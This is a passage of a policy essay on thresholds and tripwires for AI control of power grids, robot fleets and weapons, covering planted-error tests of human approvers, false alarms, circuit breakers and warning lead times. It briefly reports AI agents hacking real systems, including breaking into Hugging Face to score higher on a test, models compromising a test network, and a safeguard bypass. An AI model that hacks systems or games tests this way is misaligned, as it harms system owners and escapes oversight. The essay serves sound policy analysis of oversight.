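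The most informative measure is the share of planted wrong recommendations that staff refuse. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A regulator could plant 20 wrong recommendations every quarter and require staff to refuse at least 15. A crew that catches 90 percent of mistakes would pass about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent for a crew that catches 70 percent and 2 percent for a crew that catches half.

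The planted mistakes have to resemble the model's real ones, or staff will learn to recognise the fakes. A separate device has to block any that staff approve from reaching the equipment. As in the nuclear warning drills, staff who expect a test will probably be more careful than usual, but that extra care is useful during live work. If a crew fails the test, the model should be treated as having execution authority over the actions that crew approves.

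### Granted control and control an AI could take

Everything so far concerns authority that owners have given to AI systems, knowingly or not. There is now much stronger evidence that models can also break into systems, at least in some conditions. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), they succeeded in all 23 completed runs.

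The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, that no people or AI systems were defending the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small and had no real users. It represented a research company, so the result doesn't show that the same models could operate a power station's breakers. However, the models started with no login credentials for the network's Windows systems and gained administrative control of the target, while a register of granted authority would still have listed them as controlling nothing.

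Regulators should therefore record how much equipment each model has permission to operate and how much it could reach if it tried. A utility could estimate the second figure by letting the model attack an isolated copy of the utility's network. A model with permission to switch 300 MW might be able to reach 1,900 MW, which would put it over the illustrative 1,500 MW limit for power grids. The copy should be isolated because in July some agents under test took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

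The second figure is much less certain. It can go up when a developer releases a better model, even if the utility has changed nothing. AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, so a failed attack proves little and the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It would still help a utility decide which connections to cut or make one-way.

### False alarms

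Any of these methods will sometimes accuse an innocent operator. Suppose a regulator uses software to monitor the logs of 1,000 sites, ten of which are in breach. The software detects 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant sites.

| | In breach | Following the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 50 |
| No alarm | 1 | about 940 |

An alarm is less likely to be real when breaches are rare, as is also true of missile warnings. With ten sites in breach, only about 15 percent of the alarms are real, although the software sounds accurate. With 100 sites in breach, the same software would produce 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so about two-thirds would be real.

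The alarms still help inspectors decide where to look. Inspectors who visited all 59 flagged sites and missed nothing would find nine breaches, compared with an average of fewer than one at 59 sites chosen at random. A second check with the same accuracy would cut the list to about eight real breaches and two or three false alarms, but it would miss one more real breach. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, because two checks that rely on the same faulty log will make the same mistake.

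Governments would have to decide how many false accusations they can tolerate. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, written before the European treaty was complete, lists the desired chances of detecting a violation and of falsely accusing the Warsaw Pact among the key policy decisions. SIPRI's researchers recommended combining random visits with ones that follow up a suspicion, because intelligence can mislead. The same mixture would suit AI, since a regulator that only follows alarms will never find the kinds of breach its software can't detect. The regulator would also have to test whether the detection rate is 90 percent, perhaps by staging breaches at sites that agree to it.

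## What would happen after a crossing

Most proposals don't say who must respond once inspectors have confirmed that an operator is over a limit. The possible responses range from questioning to bombing. For most of the useful ones in between, only the owner clearly has authority today, and the owner usually has the most to lose from them.

### The range of responses

| Response | Who can order it now | What it costs |
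|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Utility regulators, safety agencies, military inspectors | Staff time |
| Freeze expansion | The owner; planning authorities, for new buildings | Lost growth |
| Restore human approval | The owner; commanders, for weapons | Wages and slower work |
| Disconnect the AI system | The owner; governments, in some emergencies | Whatever the system does better than its replacement |
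| Disable the machines | The owner or manufacturer; courts, in some cases | All the work the machines do |
| Sanction the owner | Regulators and courts; other governments, if the owner is a state | Lawsuits, lost trade, retaliation |
| Use force | Police at home; heads of government abroad | Deaths, and possibly a war |

The costs of these responses differ greatly. If an operator had 600,000 robots on one update server, and each did $240,000 of work a year, as in Forethought's calculation, disabling the fleet would cost about $395 million a day. If the operator had been adding 1,000 robots a week, a four-week freeze on additions would leave it 4,000 robots short of its plan, a shortfall that would cost $2.6 million a day by the end. Restoring human approval, with one supervisor for every 20 robots, would require 30,000 people on duty at a time, or about 126,000 in total to cover every hour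 of the week. At $40,000 a year each, their wages would come to $14 million a day. An operator that size could probably afford the wages, but it couldn't hire 126,000 people quickly.

Governments have limited powers over machines. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory needs a federal court order to close it if the owner won't cooperate. A mine inspector can order everyone out immediately. Both powers exist to protect workers, so neither is likely to help with a factory that has no workers. On the power grid, the US energy secretary can issue emergency orders once the president declares a grid security emergency. But the law was written for attacks and solar storms, and a utility that had given one AI model control of too many megawatts probably wouldn't qualify. Montana dropped a shutdown rule that might have filled this gap for power plants and water systems.

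### Circuit breakers and reactor shutdowns

US stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall sharply, a practice they adopted after the crash of October 1987. Trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent, though neither halt applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading until the next day. In March 2020, the 7 percent rule stopped the market four times without anyone having to argue about whether to stop it.

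Conditions for these trading halts were unusually good. Everyone can see the index, a 15-minute pause does little harm, and trading resumes automatically. The exchanges and their regulator had also agreed on the rules years earlier, so no official had to take the blame for closing the market.

A badly chosen threshold can still do harm. In January 2016 China introduced stock market circuit breakers at 5 and 7 percent. The thresholds were so close together that traders apparently rushed to sell before the second breaker ended trading for the day. That breaker closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators dropped the scheme. A company that expected a freeze at 100,000 robots might likewise place a huge order at 95,000.

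Nuclear reactors need a faster response. Sensors measure neutron levels, pressure and temperature, and if the readings pass a set limit, control rods stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Many designs have four separate sensor channels and shut down when any two show readings past the limit. Suppose that in some period each channel has a 1 percent chance of giving a false alarm and, in a real emergency, a 1 percent chance of missing it. If the channels fail independently, the chance of a false shutdown is about 0.06 percent, and the system would miss about four emergencies in a million. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000 MW reactor loses $1.2 million in sales for each day it is off, which is small compared with the cost of a meltdown.

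A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out power to their cooling systems and three melted down. Removing an AI system can also leave a hazard. If one model controls 2,500 MW of generation across ten utilities, cutting it off without a replacement could use up most of the grid's ordinary reserves. Operators would have to switch the equipment to fixed rules before removing the model.

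### Which limits could trigger a response automatically

| Tripwire | Is the measurement clear? | Is there a cheap, reversible response? | Who could be given authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts one model can switch | Yes, if suppliers declare shared models | Yes, slowing the equipment or returning it to fixed rules | The grid operator, through its connection agreements |
| Hours to manual fallback | Yes, after a drill | Mostly, since staff can take back some of the work | The utility's regulator |
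| Largest shared control channel | Fairly, once somebody traces the software | Yes, adding no more machines to the channel | Nobody obvious |
| Robot doubling time | Only after agreeing what counts as a robot | No, if growth is as valuable as Forethought expects | Nobody obvious |
| Share of strikes without approval | Only to insiders | Not during a war | The military's own command |
| Time for a nuclear decision | Only to insiders | Not for a state that fears a first strike | The leader whose time is short |

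The megawatt limit comes closest to working like a circuit breaker, because grid operators already disconnect equipment that breaks technical rules and could add this limit to those rules. The military limits are furthest from working this way, because the people who would have to comply with the response also control the measurement.

Automatic responses give attackers a new target. Someone who faked a few readings could get a city's batteries disconnected during a heat wave. Requiring two independent sources to agree, as reactors do, would make this harder, and so would keeping the automatic response mild.

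A sensible arrangement would automate the freeze on further expansion and leave anything more severe to people. If a model controlled more than 1,500 MW, the illustrative limit for power grids, the grid operator's software would block any new equipment from being connected to it until a named official lifted the freeze and published the reason. The company that wants to expand would then have to make the case for it, whereas at present an official who wants to stop an expansion has to persuade everybody else.

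### Syria's chemical weapons

If a limit has no automatic response, leaders have to decide what to do when somebody crosses it. On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama said that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria would be a red line and would change his calculus. He did not say how many weapons would count, who would judge the evidence or what the United States would do.

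By June 2013 the US government had concluded that Syrian forces had used small amounts of sarin, a nerve agent, several times. It responded by promising the rebels more support. On 21 August rockets filled with sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus. The US estimated that they killed more than 1,400 people, though other counts were lower. Britain's parliament voted against joining a strike. Obama then said he had decided to attack but would ask Congress first, and Congress looked likely to refuse.

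Russia offered a way out by proposing that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan on 14 September, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By late June 2014, the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared had left the country.

The red line on Syria's use of chemical weapons partly worked, though people often cite it as proof that red lines are empty. The threat of a strike probably helped produce the deal to remove those weapons, which eliminated far more nerve agent than bombing could safely have destroyed. But Syria had not declared everything, and in April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase.

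The vague threshold did the most damage early on, when small attacks drew a small response. A government could exploit the same vagueness by gradually extending a model's authority over its weapons. The disarmament deal would be harder to repeat with AI models, because ships can remove chemicals, but a government that surrenders a model can keep a copy.

### An order without a threshold

In June 2026 the US government acted against an AI company within hours, but without a published threshold. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, it disabled both models for all customers. The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way of bypassing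 Fable's safeguards, and said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The government lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the original order an escalation in the use of export controls.

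A government can disconnect a model quickly if a law already allows it, and can reverse the decision. But other developers could not tell from the order what they had to avoid. Anthropic said that it supports a government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Sudden disconnection could also endanger infrastructure. A water company that ran its pumps with a model under such an order might lose the model the same evening, even if the night shift no longer knew how to run the pumps without it.

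### How AI companies have handled their own thresholds

AI companies have the most experience with written thresholds for AI. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

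Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

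Ambiguity should be less of a problem for physical tripwires, because megawatts are easier to measure than dangerous knowledge. The other reasons apply equally to a factory owner or an army. The change also shows that a promise is weak when the party it constrains can rewrite it. A legal limit might not fail in the same way, because a company can't repeal a law.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. This is a useful precedent for utilities, which could report that their planned purchases will take them over a limit next year, while the plans are still easy to change.

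Later that month Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him presenting it as a proactive choice to meet a higher standard. The delay shows that a company will accept a real setback, even just after going public, but it is weak evidence that a crossing will reliably cause a pause, because managers chose both the timing and the length.

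OpenAI has also paused work more than once this year. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had to pause training after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). In August the company paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, after concluding that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability and strengthening its protections (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). The release was initially limited to a set of organisations (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*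 (2026)).

In this case, a threshold led to more testing and stronger safeguards, but not a permanent stop. OpenAI's next decision was stricter. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Shelving an unreleased product is much easier than removing a system that people already rely on. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A city that found a fault in the model running its water supply might have no earlier version that still worked with its equipment. The GPT-6.1 decision is therefore good evidence for checks before installation, but little evidence of whether anyone would disconnect a model afterwards.

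Pausing one system can also achieve less than expected if work continues on another. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of these waits using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays were no longer than this because researchers kept using the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. A freeze on one robot channel would have the same weakness if the owner could connect new robots to another channel.

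Outside monitoring alone wouldn't ensure that a company acts after a crossing. Karpf (2026), in *...Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of independent evaluators to banking regulators, because banks obey their regulators for fear of serious government penalties. An evaluator who can only publish a report depends on the company's good will.

### Deterrence by sabotage

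Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will restrain each other by threatening sabotage, since they can't rely on a regulator to do it. They think a voluntary halt at a danger threshold would fail because militaries want the same capabilities that are supposed to trigger it. Without verification, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

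Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state is close to building an AI system that could dominate the world, its rivals are in danger whether that state keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say it already describes the situation between the great powers.

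The response would escalate in steps:

1. spying on the developer
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by burying its data centres, since this would make construction take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. To prevent mistakes, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to a crossing, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service.

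Nobody has agreed on what should trigger the first attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds among the hard, open-ended problems. A government might attack a harmless project out of nervousness or, out of caution, wait until it was too late.

The threat may also be too weak. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the state building the system, that sabotage would cost it 1, and that sabotage works with probability q. The state will go ahead if

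10 × (1 − q) > 1 × q

which is true unless q is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If rivals could also impose further losses worth 9, the required probability would drop to 50 percent. But those losses would have to come from the top of the ladder, where the risk of war between nuclear powers is greatest. In a nuclear exchange, the attacker loses its cities. A sabotaged developer may just restore a saved copy and continue a few months later.

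Sabotage looks even less suitable as a response to AI control of physical systems. Robots and factories are more spread out than a data centre, which makes them harder to disable unless they share a control channel. An attack on the update server for 600,000 robots might stop them all, but it might also leave them running with nobody able to correct them. Disrupting the AI on a rival's power grid would hurt hospitals before it hurt the government, and interfering with a rival's nuclear warning system could start a war.

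### Why AI researchers disagree about red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about limits on AI systems that do AI research. They defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments, which is close to a tripwire. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

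Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good idea. Their objections were practical. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less well it represents the intended danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without extreme surveillance. A red line may also block useful work if it comes too early, and is useless if it comes too late. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

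Almost all the participants in Field and colleagues' study favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. The result is suggestive at best. The researchers invited 182 people, recruited some through personal contacts and did not sample at random, so the answers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. The questions also weren't about AI control of infrastructure or weapons. The complaint about concreteness still applies to tripwires on that kind of control, since a limit in megawatts is easy to check but ignores location. The objection about surveillance is weaker for power stations, which regulators already inspect.

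### Dependence and rivalry

Even a clear crossing may go unanswered if responding has become too expensive. A utility, for example, might lose $1 million a day while staff took over from its AI system. In the first year, the takeover would take one day and cost $1 million. Five years later, after retirements and layoffs, the utility would need 90 days to hire and train people, at a cost of $90 million. If a crossing meant a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion accident, the expected loss would be $20 million in both cases. Disconnecting the system would be an easy decision in the first year but would look like a waste of money five years later.

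If the chance of an accident were 10 percent, disconnecting would be worthwhile even in the fifth year. But the managers probably couldn't tell a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent one, and they would be certain about the $90 million. An automatic rule would help until the cost grew large enough for the utility to lobby against the rule. Paying for drills and spare staff from the start would be safer, because it would keep the response cheap.

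Rivalry can discourage a response even when it is cheap. Suppose that two countries have both crossed a limit on robot production, and that Country A's gains, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

| | Country B freezes | Country B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country A freezes | 3 | −5 |
| Country A continues | 5 | 0 |

Country A does better by continuing, whatever Country B does. Country B faces the same choice, so both continue and get nothing, although each would gain 3 if both froze. A penalty of more than 2 for continuing would make a joint freeze stable, because neither country would gain by abandoning it. But if each expected the other to continue, neither would freeze first unless the penalty exceeded 5. No international body can currently impose a penalty like that on the United States or China.

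Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes the risks of AI more acute. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a six-week delay is substantial. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

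Rivalry is strongest for factories and weapons, where the first company or country to return control to humans may lose customers or a war. It hardly affects water systems, because households can't switch to another city's water when their own supplier does the same. Regulators could therefore start with water systems without waiting for other countries, provided they act while staff can still run the pumps.

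## Whether the warning would come early enough

A response that would have worked in March may be useless by December. A tripwire gives enough warning only if

lead time > reporting delay + decision time + time to act

The reporting delay is how long it takes the people who must respond to learn that a tripwire has been crossed. Decision time is how long they then need to agree on a response, and the time to act is how long that response takes to work. Lead time is the time from the crossing until the critical level is reached, beyond which the response would no longer work.

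### Steady growth

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, its lead time is

doubling time × log2(critical level / threshold)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the threshold and the critical level. Suppose that a country could no longer regain control once 800,000 robots acted without human approval, and that it sets its threshold at 100,000. All the critical levels here are illustrations, since nobody has established a real one. The number of robots must double three times to get from the threshold to the critical level, which takes 36 months if it doubles every year. If reporting takes 12 months, deciding 12 and acting 6, the country needs 30 months and has six to spare.

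Lead time depends heavily on the doubling time. Industrial robots now take about eight years to double, so three doublings would take 24 years, long enough for almost any bureaucracy to respond. According to Forethought, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, and at that rate three doublings would take six years. Forethought also thinks that very advanced machines might eventually double in days or weeks, and offers rats, which can double in about six weeks, as a cautious comparison. At the rats' rate, there would be almost 22 doublings in 30 months, so a threshold meant to give 30 months' warning would have to be about one three-millionth of the critical level. A tripwire that depends on people meeting to decide on a response therefore has to go off during the early, slow doublings.

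### Growth that speeds up

The formula overestimates the warning time if growth accelerates. Forethought estimates that the growth rate will double after one to five doublings of the stock. It based this range mostly on other industries because it found no trustworthy data on robots. The investment firm ARK Invest puts the figure for robots at one doubling but doesn't publish its raw data. The table assumes that the first doubling after the crossing takes 12 months and that growth speeds up gradually after that.

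| Growth rate doubles after | Length of the three doublings, in months | Lead time | Margin over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 + 12 + 12 | 36 | 6 |
| Five doublings | 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 | 31.5 | 1.5 |
| Three doublings | 12 + 9.5 + 7.6 | 29 | −1 |
| One doubling | 12 + 6 + 3 | 21 | −9 |

The tripwire clearly fails in the fastest case. The third row matches the rate at which people across the economy have learned to cut costs, and its result is too close to tell whether the tripwire would fail.

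The country could restore its margin by lowering the threshold. In the fastest case the growth rate is proportional to the stock, so the lead time in months is

3 × (critical level / threshold − 1)

where 3 is the length of the last doubling before the critical level. A threshold at one eleventh of the critical level would give exactly 30 months. One thirteenth, or about 62,000 robots, would give 36 and restore the six-month margin. This assumes that growth was already accelerating before the crossing, so that the earlier doublings were slower. If the stock had doubled steadily every year until it reached 100,000, the threshold would have to be about 42,000.

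Faster reporting alone can't restore the full margin. Deciding and acting take up 18 of the 21 months, so even instant reporting would leave only three months to spare. The country would also have to decide faster. For example, it could report within one month and decide within eight.

A tripwire on the doubling time itself could also go off too late. Suppose it goes off at the start of a doubling that takes 12 months. In the fastest case, the next doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. All the doublings, including the first, would then take less than 24 months in total, so the country would not get the 30 months it needs, however high the critical level is. A tripwire at a two-year doubling time could leave up to 48 months, but solar panels and smartphones would have set it off without endangering anyone.

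### How long the delays really are

The International Federation of Robotics published its count of industrial robots for 2025 on 24 September 2026. If the stock had passed a threshold on the last day of 2025, the public would have found out almost nine months later. If it had passed the threshold on the first day, the delay would have been almost 21 months. The average delay is about 15 months, so the 12 months in the example is optimistic. Adding 18 months for deciding and acting brings the worst case to 39 months, which is too long even for steady growth with a one-year doubling time. Figures for professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, are published no sooner. The federation reported on 30 September that sales of these robots rose 24 percent in 2025 (*117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application*, 2026).

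A regulator could project old figures forward. If the number of robots doubled every year, the true stock on publication day would be about 1.7 times the published figure. But the projection requires the current growth rate, and old figures are least reliable when that rate is changing.

Faster counts exist, but they disagree. By late August, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) had listed three estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of the year: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, reported a fourth, also for China alone. The highest estimate is about twice the lowest. The firm behind the 22,000 figure found that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year, or doubled about every six months. A regulator therefore couldn't tell whether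 shipments had passed a threshold six months ago or were only now reaching it. A rough count is still more useful than a precise one that arrives nine months late, because shipments would have grown almost threefold by then.

The new state laws on AI incidents require much faster reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. California allows 15 days, according to the text of its law on Counsel Stack. Both states require developers to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

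These deadlines cover only part of the reporting delay. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, although an analysis for the State Assembly describes them as running from the incident itself. A developer that took a year to notice a problem would still meet the deadline if it reported it two weeks later. New York also defines most incidents by the harm they cause, so the report would usually come after somebody had been hurt, and the number of robots on one server would never count as an incident by itself. The better model for a tripwire is New York's rule that large developers normally submit summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, even if nobody thinks anything is wrong. If companies counted their machines every quarter and reported within a month, the delay would be between one and four months.

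Decisions can take far longer than reports. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty in about 14 months, from October 1996 to December 1997, but it took another 15 months to enter into force, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe took 20 months to negotiate, after earlier talks had failed for more than 15 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention took over a decade. Talks on autonomous weapons began with a mandate in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and will now run until 2028. "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said at the November conference, ABC News reported.

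Over those 15 years, a stock that doubled every year would grow more than 30,000-fold. Governments that begin negotiating only after a tripwire is crossed will therefore almost certainly be too late. They can realistically decide within 12 months if they have already agreed on the response and only need to confirm the crossing. A single government can move faster, as the United States did in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models.

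How long it takes to act on a warning depends on the response. Software can block new machines from connecting the same day the warning comes, but training people is slow. An American nuclear plant typically needs 18 months to two years to train a reactor operator. After President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, officials expected to rebuild the workforce in about two years, but it took closer to ten. Flights continued in the meantime because supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike filled in. A utility that had relied on AI for a decade might have no such substitutes.

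If acting took 24 months instead of 6, the country in the example would need 48 months and have only 36. It should therefore freeze growth first, which stops the stock from getting closer to the critical level, and then train people. A freeze works less well for dependence, because the remaining experts keep retiring during it.

### Control that changes overnight

An update or an intruder can change who controls machines that people installed years ago. Suppose that 40,000 robots in one country act without approval, while another 900,000 need approval but could lose that safeguard through a remote update. On Monday, the count of robots acting without approval is 40 percent of the threshold. If an update removes the safeguard overnight, the count on Tuesday is 940,000, which is already past the critical level, so the warning gives no lead time.

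One remedy is to count every machine that a software change could switch to running without supervision. If the stock doubled every year, that total would have reached 100,000 a little over three years earlier. Factories that could be converted should be counted too, because Forethought expects existing plants to switch to making robots during the transition, which would speed up production before anyone built a new plant. The drawback is three years of restrictions on robots that people were supervising properly, most of which might never have lost that supervision.

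A cheaper remedy is to slow the conversion down. If a device outside the update server's control limited software changes to 10,000 robots a day, the count would take six days to reach the threshold and another 70 to reach the critical level. A report within 15 days of crossing the threshold would leave 55 days to decide and act. But an urgent security fix would then take 94 days to reach all 940,000 robots, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime. Exempting urgent fixes would solve that problem, but an attacker would then try to pass off a malicious update as an urgent fix.

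### Steps too small to notice

Suppose a regulator reviews any company that increases the capacity under AI control by more than 10 percent in a year. A company that grows by 9 percent a year, as the world's stock of industrial robots did in 2025, would never face a review, but after 24 years it would have eight times as much capacity under AI control. Loss of skill can be just as gradual. At the imaginary water company, takeover time rose from two hours to seven in three years. That could have happened through 20 retirements that each added 15 minutes, an increase few managers would object to.

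The remedy is a cumulative limit, which compares today's level with a fixed standard instead of with last year's. At the same rate of decline, which adds an hour and 40 minutes each year, the water company would cross its five-hour limit three years before the critical level of ten hours, when its tanks would run out. With a drill every year, the company might take 12 months to notice the crossing, one month to decide and 18 to train new staff, or 31 months in total. With a drill every two years, it could need 43 months, seven more than it would have.

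Cumulative limits can be unfair to whoever comes last. If one model may switch at most 1,500 MW and already controls 1,499 MW, the owner of a 2 MW battery can't join, although that battery is no more dangerous than the hundreds before it. A regulator could raise the limit for operators that pass a demanding test, such as running for a day without the model. That would recover some of the benefits lost to the limit, but if the test were too easy, the model's control would gradually grow again.

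### When nobody knows the critical level

Nobody knows how many robots would be too many, and the number can change. If a better model could do with 400,000 robots what used to take 800,000, the lead time would shrink by one doubling time without anyone building another robot.

Suppose that experts consider 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 million robots equally likely to be the critical level, that the number of robots doubles every year, and that responding takes 30 months.

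| Threshold | Chance of enough time | How much too early, if the critical level is 32 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60% | 2.5 years |
| 500,000 | 80% | 3.5 years |
| 250,000 | 100% | 4.5 years |

Each halving of the threshold adds a year of lead time. If the critical level turns out to be high, it also adds a year in which people needlessly go without the extra robots. In practice, experts might disagree by much more than a factor of 16, and then any threshold low enough to be safe could leave people needlessly without those robots for a long time.

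One AI company researcher told Field and colleagues that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. This is probably true of most single numbers chosen now, which is a good reason to review thresholds regularly. But a company about to reach a limit will always have an argument for raising it. Regulators could be allowed to lower a threshold immediately but required to wait a year before raising one.

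Setting several thresholds would reduce the harm from being wrong. The first could require monthly counts, which would cut the reporting delay from 12 months to one. The second could require governments to settle their response in advance, which might cut decision time from 12 months to two. Including six months to act, the total time would drop from 30 months to nine. Even in the fastest case of accelerating growth, the country could then set its strictest limit at about 133,000 robots (one sixth of the critical level) instead of 62,000 (one thirteenth) and keep its six-month margin.

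How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each alarm sets off. If a response reliably prevents the harm, it is worth its cost whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds the cost divided by the harm. For a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, the figure Karnofsky used in choosing capability tripwires, a freeze that costs $2 billion requires at least a 2 percent chance. Monthly counts that cost $20 million require only a 0.02 percent chance, so the first threshold could be wrong 4,999 times out of 5,000 and still be worth having. The larger problem may be that officials who have seen ten harmless alarms are slow to react to the eleventh. Regulators could treat the monthly counts as routine paperwork and sound an alarm only when somebody has to stop building.
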